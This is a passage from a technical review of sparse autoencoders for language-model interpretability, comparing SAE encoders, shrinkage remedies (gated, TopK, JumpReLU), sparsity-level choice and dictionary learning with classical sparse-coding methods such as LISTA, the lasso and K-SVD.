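| FISTA (a faster ISTA), 1 iteration | 21 | 22 |

The one-layer encoder with a soft threshold is the most like an SAE's encoder. It is far better than one iteration of FISTA, so learning helps. Adding a single refinement halves its error. FISTA needed 18 iterations with 100 atoms, and 35 with 400, to match LISTA with one refinement. Gregor and LeCun explain that LISTA only has to work on inputs like those it was trained on, whereas FISTA works on any input.

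They also explained why one layer is not enough. If two atoms are edges at nearly the same angle, a one-layer encoder responds to both whenever either is present, because it computes each weight independently of the others. They wrote that such an encoder "cannot possibly exhibit any kind of competition". The first papers on SAEs for language models, published 13 years later, used one-layer encoders.

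The error figures don't carry over directly to SAEs, because Gregor and LeCun trained their encoders to predict the optimal codes for a fixed dictionary. An SAE is trained without target codes and learns its dictionary along with its encoder.

More accurate codes also improved the final task less than we might expect. Gregor and LeCun used a related encoder on handwritten digits, with refinements that change one weight at a time. Ten refinements cut its code error from 0.70 to 0.22, but the error of a classifier using the codes fell only from 1.66% to 1.42%, and exact codes gave 1.33%. A classifier can learn to tolerate two similar atoms that are always active together, but they would mislead someone who reads the code as a list of the concepts present.

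### What the classical guarantee covers

The classical theory gives a condition under which the right code can be found. It depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. If x is an exact combination of k atoms and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then both orthogonal matching pursuit and ℓ1 minimization recover its code. Valentin and colleagues take this result from a 2007 paper by Joel Tropp and Anna Gilbert.

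We can derive the condition for the greedy method by comparing inner products. Let a be the largest absolute weight among the k active atoms. The inner product of x with that atom is at least a − (k − 1)μa in absolute value, because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can cancel at most μa. The inner product with an inactive atom is at most kμa in absolute value. The greedy method therefore picks an active atom whenever 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. After it refits the weights, the residual is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument also applies to the next pick.

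The example dictionary has μ = 0.8, the overlap between d₂ and d₃. The condition becomes k < 1.125, so it covers codes with one active atom, such as the code for (3, 4), but not codes with two, such as the code for (3, 1).

An overcomplete dictionary cannot have zero coherence, because its atoms cannot all be perpendicular. The Welch bound, from 1974, says how small the coherence of m atoms in d dimensions can possibly be:

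μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model that interpretability researchers often study, has activations with 2,304 dimensions. With 4,096 atoms the bound is 0.0138, so even the best possible dictionary has a guarantee only up to k = 36. With 16,384 atoms the bound is 0.0193 and the guarantee ends at k = 26. Valentin and colleagues evaluated dictionaries of both sizes on this model at k = 20, 40 and 80. The theorem covers no dictionary of either size at k = 40 or 80, which are common settings for SAEs.

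Learned dictionaries are far from the best possible. Valentin and colleagues found that the dictionaries their own algorithm learned contained many pairs of atoms with a cosine similarity close to one, and a single such pair reduces the guarantee to k = 1.

The codes may still be correct, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is pessimistic in two ways. It uses the worst pair of atoms to represent the whole dictionary, even though that pair only affects activations that involve it. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" for this reason. The derivation also assumes that the harmful effects of all the overlaps add up, when in practice many of them cancel.

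As a rough calculation, suppose 16,384 atoms are chosen at random in 2,304 dimensions. A typical pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but the largest among the 134 million pairs is about 0.12, so the guarantee ends at k = 4. If 40 atoms are active, each with weight 1, their overlaps with an inactive atom would add up to about 0.8 if they all had the same sign. With random signs, the sum is typically about 0.13, and the largest across the 16,000 inactive atoms is about 0.5. The active atoms' inner products with the input are around 1, and the lowest is about 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore usually pick out all 40 active atoms in a single step, even though the theorem only covers a tenth as many.

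This calculation is encouraging for one-pass encoders, but it assumes that the atoms are random and equally strong. Real concepts are related, and a weakly active atom can easily fall below the interference from strong ones. Vompa reports that the weights in language-model activations fall off steeply from the strongest to the weakest, and that methods that subtract the strong atoms first do better on these activations.

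### Linear and nonlinear decoding

We can ask more precisely what a simple encoder can do by counting dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that interpretability researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, x = Dz. Linear accessibility, which does not follow from linear representation, means that we can read off each concept's weight by taking the inner product of x with a fixed vector.

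Suppose there are m concepts, at most k of them active at once, and we want a method that works for every possible combination. If the decoder can be nonlinear, compressed sensing shows that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. For linear decoders, Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that k² log m is enough. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to a million concepts with 100 active. Leaving out the unknown constants, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. By these estimates, a language model with 4,096 dimensions would have enough for nonlinear decoding but not for linear decoding.

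The required number of dimensions grows with the square of k because, in the worst case, the disturbances from all the active concepts add up. Each of the k active concepts can disturb the reading of another concept by up to μ, so the total disturbance can reach kμ, and μ must be smaller than about 1/k. For random directions, the coherence μ shrinks only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many dimensions. The harder part of the proof was showing that no better choice of directions and reading vectors avoids this.

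The 20,000 figure is an illustration, not a proven minimum. The lower bound leaves out constants and applies only if the permitted error is above √5 · k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 in this example. Since the weights lie between −1 and 1, an error that large would make the readings useless. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states the bound for values of k that grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of concepts, which is about 14 for a million concepts.

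The result matters for SAEs because Garg and colleagues extended it to decoders with a bias and a ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if an encoder entry is positive for every activation that contains a concept and zero for every other, a threshold on the inner product would also separate them. The linear case therefore still covers an SAE's encoder, despite its nonlinearity.

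As with the coherence condition, typical inputs are much easier than the worst ones. Vompa proved that for random directions and any one fixed set of active concepts, linear decoding works with high probability if the number of dimensions is proportional to k log m, which is nearly the same as for nonlinear decoding. A simple encoder therefore does worse mainly on unlucky combinations, in which many active concepts overlap with the same inactive one.

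### A proof that the encoder falls short

The amortization gap is the difference between the codes a learned encoder produces and the best codes an algorithm could find by solving for each input separately. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE with more atoms than dimensions always has such a gap, even where compressed sensing guarantees that the codes can be recovered.

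The proof is by contradiction. Assume that an encoder ReLU(Ex) returns the right code for every activation with one or two active atoms, and let G = ED. The entry Gᵢⱼ is what row i of the encoder computes when atom j is present with weight 1.

- If only atom i is active, entry i of the output must be 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1. All the other outputs must be zero, so the off-diagonal entries of G are zero or negative.
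- If atoms i and j are both active with weight 1, entry i of the encoder computes Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ = 1 + Gᵢⱼ. This must still be 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
- The same holds for every pair, so G is the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m.
- But G is a product of matrices that pass through only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d. This is impossible when m > d.

The rows of E can cancel all the interference when the atoms are linearly independent, but some must remain when there are more atoms than dimensions. ReLU removes the remaining interference when it is negative and the atom is inactive. Otherwise, the interference distorts the code. O'Neill and colleagues leave out biases for simplicity and state that the theorem also holds with them. They note that it does not apply to LISTA, which refines the code repeatedly rather than applying a single matrix followed by a ReLU. The theorem is a precise version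 of a limitation of one-pass encoders that Gregor and LeCun described in 2010.

The theorem rules out only an encoder that is exactly right for every sparse code. It does not give the size of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and contrast the theorem with earlier ones from 2018 and 2019, which showed that one-layer autoencoders can recover the active atoms of most randomly drawn codes if the autoencoders start close enough to the true dictionary. Both results are correct, and an encoder's gap could be too small to matter.

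Vafaii, Olshausen and colleagues proved a more general version in which the activations are noisy and the encoder only has to give the probability that an atom is active. If the atom partly overlaps with another one, no function of a single fixed inner product gives this probability correctly for every activation. The evidence from the grass has to count for less when the roof is wet, and a fixed set of weights can't make that adjustment. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not Top-k, which compares each atom's score with all the others. This competition is limited, though. In the example with atoms a, b and c, an encoder that used the atoms as its weights and kept the two largest scores would still choose a and b.

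### Measuring the gap

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with known atoms and codes. Most of their experiments used 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. At these sizes, the classical guarantee ends at k = 2 active atoms even for the best dictionary, so this is another case just outside the guarantee. They matched each true atom to a learned one and used the average correlation between the true and recovered weights as the score.

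They began by separating the encoder from the dictionary. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. When they fixed the true dictionary and trained on reconstruction, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher. Starting with the SAE's code and optimizing it for each input gave the best result in that setting.

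When every method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding with per-input optimization recovered the codes over 10% better than the SAE, and both sparse coding and MLPs recovered the atoms about 10% better. Sparse coding's advantage held at nearly all the sizes tested and was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible. A standard lasso solver did better still. Making some atoms much more common than others, as in real language data, narrowed sparse coding's lead.

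The training set in these experiments had only about a thousand examples, which may favour methods that don't have to learn an encoder. In a larger test of encoders on known codes, with 1,000 atoms (20 active) in 200 dimensions and 500,000 examples, the MLP's lead over the SAE was slightly bigger, which suggests that more data alone does not close the gap. The SAEs had ReLU encoders, so the experiments don't show how Top-k and JumpReLU versions would have done.

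Nobody knows the true codes for a language model, so O'Neill and colleagues tested interpretability instead. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. One used an SAE encoder, one used an MLP encoder, and the third used the locally competitive algorithm, an iterative method related to ISTA, with 100 steps per batch. They scored 500 atoms per method with an automated test like the one Bricken and colleagues had used. GPT-4o wrote and checked the descriptions of the atoms.

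| Encoder | Relative reconstruction error | Average number of active atoms | Median F1 of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | about 18.6 | about 0.6 |

The MLP's atoms were easier to describe, and it reconstructed the activations better with fewer of them. This is evidence against one form of Bricken and colleagues' worry about strong encoders, that they would produce less interpretable atoms. It doesn't settle whether the model uses the MLP's atoms, since atoms from a shuffled model can also score well on this kind of test.

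In theory, the iterative method should have been the most accurate of the three, but its atoms scored no better than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which they had not tuned for data of this size. They can't explain why the MLP did so well. Like the SAE, the MLP computes its codes in one pass, so its success supports using deeper encoders more than solving each input separately.

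### Replacing the encoder in practice

Researchers can replace an SAE's encoder without retraining anything. O'Neill and colleagues recount that in 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept an SAE's learned atoms but computed the codes with gradient pursuit instead of the encoder. Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies published in 2008, chooses atoms greedily like orthogonal matching pursuit, but replaces the full refit with a gradient step that takes less computation. O'Neill and colleagues tried the same kind of swap with plain gradient descent. It barely improved the codes when the SAE had learned its own dictionary, although they note that a pursuit algorithm might have done better. *From Flat to Hierarchical* instead trains an SAE with matching pursuit as its encoder, to find hierarchies of concepts.

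The shared encoder may also be behind several known faults of SAEs. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied four of them:

- Feature absorption: an atom for a general concept stays inactive where a more specific atom has taken over its role.
- Feature splitting: one concept is spread over several narrower atoms.
- Dead latents: some atoms are never active.
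- Dense latents: some atoms are active on a large share of inputs.

They found that making the codes sparser usually worsened several of these faults, and attributed this to amortized inference. To test this, they replaced the shared encoder with methods that partly or fully optimize each input's code, and the faults became significantly milder. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the suspected cause. But the way codes are computed during training also affects which atoms the SAE learns, so the improvement could have come from better codes, a better dictionary or both. Optimizing the code of every input takes a lot of compute, so they propose a compromise that groups closely related atoms.

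Vafaii and colleagues describe the record of iterative inference on language models as mixed, and their own comparison suggests this is because refining the codes is not enough by itself. Their dictionary-learning method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It refines each code in ten steps and also uses a different rule for updating the atoms. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 atoms. On one of the tests, RAVEL, which measures how well one can change a single attribute that the model represents without disturbing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748. Another iterative method, which updated its atoms with a standard optimizer, scored only 0.685 despite taking 20 steps per code. This result fits a finding in the preprint by Barin-Pacela and colleagues that an SAE's dictionary limits recovery more than its encoder does.

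## Shrinkage and the choice of sparsity: a known bias of the lasso

In the ISTA example, the algorithm found the right atom but gave it a weight of 4 instead of 5. More iterations would not have helped, because a weight of 4 exactly minimizes the loss with its ℓ1 penalty. SAEs trained with this penalty have the same bias. Statisticians, who call it shrinkage, had described it and developed several remedies well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

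### Shrinkage in one dimension

Take a single atom of length one and an activation with strength x along it. The best non-negative weight z minimizes

(x − z)²/2 + λz.

The derivative is z − x + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ. If x is smaller than λ, this value is negative and the best allowed weight is zero. The solution is therefore

z = max(x − λ, 0).

With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 gets a weight of 4, one of strength 2 gets 1, and one of strength 0.8 gets 0. Every active weight is too small by λ, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. A feature of strength 2 loses 50%, while one of strength 5 loses 20%. The same formula holds for each atom when the atoms are perpendicular. If two active atoms have cosine similarity c, each loses λ/(1 + c) instead.

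The same λ sets both how strong a feature must be to count as active and how much every active feature shrinks. Lowering λ reduces the bias but lets in more weak features, many of which are only interference.

### What statistics had established

"Lasso" stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", and the shrinkage is the bias. Tibshirani wanted some shrinkage because smaller coefficients often predict better when the data are noisy. Shrinkage is usually less useful to interpretability researchers, because the coefficient is supposed to measure how strongly a concept is present.

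In 1994, David Donoho and Iain Johnstone analysed two rules for removing noise from wavelet coefficients. One is soft thresholding, the formula above. The other is hard thresholding, which JumpReLU resembles. It does not shrink the coefficients it keeps, so large ones have no bias. Its drawback is that the output jumps at the threshold. With a threshold of 1, moving a coefficient from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the output from 0 to 1.01.

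Jianqing Fan and Runze Li turned this tradeoff into three requirements in 2001. A good penalty should set small coefficients to zero, leave large ones nearly unbiased, and give estimates that change continuously with the data. The ℓ1 penalty fails the second requirement, and hard thresholding fails the third. Fan and Li proposed a penalty that rises like ℓ1 near zero and then flattens out, so it stops shrinking large coefficients.

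One can also use the ordinary lasso only to select variables. Nicolai Meinshausen's relaxed lasso (2007) does this, then re-estimates their coefficients with a weaker penalty or none. Meinshausen showed that using λ both to select variables and to shrink coefficients creates a conflict, because choosing λ by cross-validation for good prediction leaves many irrelevant variables in the model.

Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies replaced the penalty with a fixed number of active atoms. Their iterative hard thresholding algorithm follows the same steps as ISTA, but keeps the k largest weights after each step and sets the rest to zero.

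### Four remedies for SAEs in 2024

In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey derived the constant shrinkage for an SAE with one feature and named it feature suppression (*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*). Their training loss averages the squared error over the d dimensions, so an ℓ1 coefficient c shrinks each weight by cd/2, which is about 0.5 for their settings of c = 0.002 and d = 512. They also trained SAEs on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In each of the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the activations.

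To correct shrinkage in a trained SAE, they froze the encoder, gave each atom a scaling factor, and trained the factors and the decoder without the sparsity penalty. This cut the reconstruction error by 9% and removed 24% of the increase in perplexity caused by replacing activations with reconstructions. Retraining any part of the encoder made the codes much less sparse, because the penalty no longer kept weak atoms inactive.

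A scaling factor can't fully undo a constant loss. With λ = 1, features of strength 2 and 5 get weights of 1 and 4, which would need factors of 2 and 1.25 to correct. If one atom's strength varies over that range, no single factor corrects every weight. The one-feature model also predicts the same loss for rare and common features, but Wright and Sharkey measured larger corrections for common ones.

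Two months later, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the bias during training. Their gated SAE splits the encoder into a gate, which selects the active atoms, and a second part, which estimates their weights. The ℓ1 penalty applies only to the gate. The two parts use the same directions and differ only in a scale and a shift for each atom, adding few parameters. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active atoms as ordinary ones for a comparable reconstruction.

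The conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tests how much of this gain comes from correcting the weights. The researchers froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each atom. This removed the shrinkage but improved the reconstruction only a little. Most of the gain must have come from better encoder and decoder directions, so the ℓ1 penalty had been distorting the dictionary as well as the weights.

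In June, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK SAEs control sparsity through k, so the main training objective is the reconstruction error. They trained the largest, with 16 million atoms, on activations from GPT-4. To check for shrinkage, they fixed the set of active atoms for each activation and solved for the best weights. The weights rose on average in ReLU SAEs but showed no bias in either direction in TopK SAEs. Refitting closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two types, which agrees with the result for gated SAEs.

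The TopK design comes from Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, who derived it from a variant of iterative hard thresholding by Arian Maleki. Maleki's algorithm picks the k largest weights, refits them by least squares and repeats. Makhzani and Frey kept only the first selection and left the refitting to gradient training. They proved that one selection finds the right atoms if

kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max),

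where μ is the coherence and z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest active weights. For the best possible dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this allows 25 atoms of equal strength, but only 2 if the strongest is ten times as strong as the weakest. TopK therefore removes the bias in the weights without making the choice of atoms any more reliable.

The last of the four remedies, the JumpReLU SAE, appeared in July. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out that a ReLU encoder can underestimate weights for another reason. The negative bias that keeps wrong atoms off also lowers the weight of the right one, as in the first section's example, where a bias of −4 cut a weight of 5 to 1. A larger gain can make up for this only if the feature always has the same strength. Multiplying by 5 would restore that weight, but a strength of 10, which the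 bias cuts to 6, would become 30.

JumpReLU's separate threshold avoids this problem. In training, the penalty is λ times the number of active atoms. This number changes only when an entry crosses its threshold, so the loss for a single input gives no gradient for moving the threshold. The average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, and its gradient can be estimated from the entries that fall close to the threshold. The threshold settles where keeping a borderline atom reduces the squared error by exactly λ. For a single isolated atom, dropping a feature of strength θ adds θ² to the error, so θ = √λ. Classical hard thresholding gives the same threshold for a penalty on the number of non-zero weights.

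On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active atoms, and better than gated SAEs. Five people rated the interpretability of 405 features from the three types, and their ratings showed no clear difference between them.

### How each remedy relates to the older work

| Remedy for SAEs | Older counterpart | Older work cited | Grade |
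|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the penalty | Refitting after the lasso | The lasso and a 2009 paper on refitting | Credited borrowing |
| Gated SAE | Relaxed lasso | K-SVD, but nothing on the lasso's bias | Partial borrowing |
| TopK SAE | Iterative hard thresholding | The k-sparse autoencoder, the lasso, the relaxed lasso, K-SVD and Maleki's algorithm | Credited borrowing |
| JumpReLU SAE | Hard thresholding | Neural network papers from 2015 and 2019 | Partial borrowing |

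TopK is the clearest case. Gao and colleagues trace shrinkage to Tibshirani, base their architecture on an earlier one that they name, and use the older refitting procedure as a measuring tool.

Wright and Sharkey discuss the lasso only in an appendix, where they write that refitting after it "mirrors" their approach. They may have noticed the parallel after choosing their method. Refitting goes further than their method because it solves for new coefficients on each dataset, while their scaling factors are the same for every input.

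The gated SAE has the same central idea as the relaxed lasso, which is to apply the full penalty only to selection. The gated SAE paper takes the problem of shrinkage from Wright and Sharkey, whom it cites. It also thanks Romeo Valentin, later an author of *DB-KSVD*, for conversations about K-SVD that inspired part of the work. The older field therefore influenced the gated SAE through K-SVD, although the relaxed lasso is the older method it most resembles.

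The grade for JumpReLU is less certain. The researchers cite the classical papers on dictionary learning but trace the activation function only to a 2019 defence against adversarial attacks and a 2015 paper on autoencoders. They may have known about wavelet thresholding and seen no need to cite it. Their method of learning the threshold by gradient descent is a real addition, because Donoho and Johnstone calculated thresholds from the noise level.

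In 2025, Anthropic's recipe for training JumpReLU SAEs replaced the count of active atoms with a sum of tanh(c|z|) terms, where z is an atom's weight and each atom has length one. Like Fan and Li's penalty, each term is steep near zero and flat for large weights. With c = 1, its slope at a weight of 5 is about 0.0002, while the slope of the ℓ1 penalty is 1 everywhere.

### A wrong sparsity level gives wrong atoms

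In all these methods, the researcher decides how sparse the codes should be by setting either k or λ. Interpretability researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of active atoms per input. They usually train SAEs at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against it. This approach treats sparsity and accuracy as goals to trade off, and no value of L0 as correct in itself.

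Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that this is mistaken when features are correlated. They generated artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. The one at 18 recovered many of them correctly, but at 5 every atom mixed several features.

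A small calculation shows why. Take two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE that may use only one atom per input. The first feature occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with the second in 10%. With the correct atoms, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so these inputs contribute an average error of 0.1. Now tilt the first atom towards the second feature by an angle φ. The average error becomes

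0.4 sin²φ + 0.1(1 − sin 2φ).

This has a minimum of 0.076 at φ ≈ 13°. For small angles, the error that tilting adds grows with φ², but the error it removes grows with φ, so some tilt always reduces the total error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that in this setting the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. In a simulation with five features, an SAE that started from the correct atoms moved away from them when L0 was 1.8 instead of the true value of 2.

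Negative correlations also cause mixing. If two features rarely occur together, the atom for each gains a negative component of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of an atom for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter. Most pairs of concepts in language have little to do with each other, so this could affect a large part of a dictionary.

The result also weakens some of the evidence from 2024. The gated, TopK and JumpReLU papers all rank SAEs partly by reconstruction at a given L0. In the simulation with 50 features, the trained SAE with L0 = 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, so the usual plot would rank the true dictionary lower. Better reconstruction at low L0 is therefore not good evidence that the newer SAEs have more accurate atoms, though this does not mean they are worse than the old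 ones.

No one knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect sign of it, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Atoms that share components of the same features resemble each other more, and in the simulations the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that detect known concepts from a few atoms also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

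The figure of 200 is approximate, because on one layer of Gemma-2-2B the similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are too low. There may also be no single correct value, since at an L0 of 750 some atoms seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at high values, possibly because each atom has its own threshold.

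In the best case, the coherence condition holds only up to 25 active atoms for a dictionary of this size on Gemma-2-2B, so a value near 200 would be far outside it.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer atoms than there are features also merges correlated features. The number of atoms also affects the best L0, which fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the simulation with 50 features had only 25 atoms.

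### Older ways to choose the level

Makhzani and Frey had already found in 2013 that making k too small gives worse features. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 atoms on images of handwritten digits. At k = 100 the atoms were small local fragments, at k = 40 they were longer strokes, and at k = 10 they were "too global" and no longer divided a digit into parts. A classifier using the codes had an error of 1.54% at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10.

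Makhzani and Frey also recommended starting with a large k and lowering it during training, so that all the atoms have a chance to be trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that lowering L0 from 20 to the true value of 11 gave the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong. They do not cite Makhzani and Frey, though they cite the TopK paper, which does. This looks like independent rediscovery, but nobody close to the work has confirmed it. Their paper adds an explanation, a proof, and evidence from language models. It also cites classical results on when sparse codes and dictionaries are unique, so they knew of the older theory.

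Statisticians usually choose λ for the lasso by cross-validation, picking the value that best predicts held-out data. This works poorly for SAEs because reconstruction usually keeps improving as more atoms become active, even on held-out data. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, from the 1970s, is to choose the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. That description includes both the remaining error and the code, which gets longer with each active atom.

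Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 atoms. Identifying one takes 14 bits, and storing its weight might take another 8. If we model the remaining error as Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions, an extra atom has to reduce the squared error by about 1.3% to offset those 22 bits. The best k is the number of atoms after which the next one no longer does this. Ignacio Ramírez and Guillermo Sapiro applied MDL to sparse coding and dictionary learning in 2012.

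Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the MDL principle to interpretability in 2024 with MDL-SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it only compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. Classical MDL doesn't have this restriction. It counts the bits needed to encode the error, so it can compare SAEs that reconstruct with different accuracy. Simulations with a known L0 would be a good test of whether classical MDL picks the right value.

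### Practice in 2026

Researchers now treat shrinkage as a solved problem. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) lists six architectures designed to improve on the basic ReLU version, all of which use some form of thresholding or top-k selection. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, cites shrinkage from the ℓ1 penalty as its reason for using TopK.

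Some projects combine methods. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE for GPT-4o that its developers trained with TopK at k = 64 and then switched to a fixed JumpReLU threshold that keeps 64 atoms active on average. With a fixed threshold, whether an atom is active no longer depends on the others, so they can compute a few atoms without computing the rest.

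The choice of L0 has changed less. Shu and colleagues describe the penalty weight as balancing interpretability against accurate reconstruction. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses eight values of λ for some SAEs and k = 16, 32, 64 and 128 for others, and makes its main comparison at an L0 of 64. Matching L0 makes the comparison fair in that every SAE has the same number of active atoms. But if 64 is too low for these models, the comparison favors the SAE that mixes features most effectively.

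## Learning the dictionary: K-SVD, unused atoms and gradient training

The learning method can spoil an SAE's atoms, just as a wrong sparsity level can. SAE developers use gradient descent, which changes the encoder and the dictionary together in many small steps. Olshausen and Field also used gradient steps to learn their dictionary in 1996, but within ten years signal-processing engineers had faster algorithms that solve for the atoms directly, and K-SVD became the standard one.

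### How K-SVD updates an atom

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, designed their algorithm as a generalization of k-means clustering. K-means alternates between assigning each data point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. K-SVD alternates between computing codes and improving atoms:

1. With the dictionary fixed, compute a code with at most k active atoms for every data point. Any algorithm for finding codes will do, such as orthogonal matching pursuit.
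2. Take the atoms one at a time. For atom dⱼ, collect the data points whose codes use it and subtract the contributions of their other atoms. The remainders are the columns of a matrix E.
3. Replace dⱼ and its weights with the atom and weights that reproduce E with the smallest squared error, then go on to the next atom.

Step 3 has an exact solution. A single atom d with a list of weights w approximates E by the rank-one matrix dwᵀ. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best rank-one approximation, E ≈ σuvᵀ, where σ is the largest singular value and u and v are its singular vectors. The new atom is u and the new weights are σv.

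Suppose two data points use the atom (1, 0), and their remainders are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The best weights for this atom are 2 and 1, which leave a squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. The SVD gives σ = 3 and u = (0.71, 0.71). Replacing the atom with u changes both weights to 2.12 and reduces the error to 1.

E includes only the points that already use the atom. If E included every point, the SVD would give nearly all of them some weight on the atom, and the codes would no longer be sparse.

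Earlier algorithms kept the weights fixed while they improved the atoms. One of them, the method of optimal directions (MOD), finds the best dictionary for the current weights. In the example, the weights stay at 2 and 1, the best atom is (1, 0.8) before rescaling, and the error is 1.8. Aharon and colleagues showed that repeating Olshausen and Field's gradient step many times with fixed weights leads to the same dictionary as MOD. A single step moves only part of the way to that dictionary.

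An atom update never increases the error. If the same were true of the coding step, the error would fall steadily until the algorithm reached a local minimum. Algorithms for finding codes are approximate, so the coding step can increase the error, but one can prevent this by keeping a point's old code whenever the new one is worse. Aharon and colleagues never needed to do this in their experiments.

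The K-SVD paper tested the algorithm on 1,500 artificial data points, each a noisy combination of three atoms from a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions. K-SVD found more of the true atoms than MOD and another earlier algorithm. The paper also used K-SVD to learn 441 atoms from 11,000 image patches of 8 × 8 pixels. These problems are far smaller than those in interpretability.

### Atoms that nothing uses

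If no code uses an atom, E has no columns, so K-SVD has no data to update the atom with. SAEs have the same problem. When the encoder outputs zero for an atom on every input, ReLU is flat at those points, so the encoder weights for that atom get no gradient. The atom's own gradient is proportional to its coefficient in the code, so it is zero too. Training leaves the atom unchanged unless a change in the shared constants happens to reactivate it.

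Aharon and colleagues dealt with this by replacing any atom that appeared in too few codes. They substituted the data point that the rest of the dictionary represented worst, rescaled to length one. They found this "very effective in avoiding local minima and overfitting". When two atoms were near-duplicates, with an overlap above a threshold, they replaced one of them in the same way.

Bricken and colleagues used almost the same fix for SAEs in 2023 and called it neuron resampling. At set points in training, they looked for atoms that had been inactive for thousands of steps. They replaced each one with a rescaled input, drawn at random but favouring inputs with a high loss. They also had to reset the matching encoder weights, which K-SVD doesn't have.

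Unlike Bricken and colleagues, Aharon and colleagues also replaced atoms that were rarely used. They justified this by assuming that all atoms are equally important, which is a poor assumption for language. A strict usage threshold could have removed the Arabic-script atom that Bricken and colleagues studied, because the script was rare in their training data. When concepts differ so much in frequency, it is safer to replace only atoms that are completely inactive.

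### Why training gets stuck

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a mathematical explanation of why resampling helps. Its simplest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together, and an SAE with two atoms. The first atom is active for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second is dead. The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1 in total, whereas a dictionary with one atom per feature would have no error.

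The gradient is zero at this point. Changing only the encoder can't reduce the error while the same atoms stay active, and neither can changing only the decoder. The paper calls such a point a partial minimum. It proves that one exists for every division of the features among the atoms, if some atom responds to several features and an encoder can produce that division. All these partial minima have a positive error.

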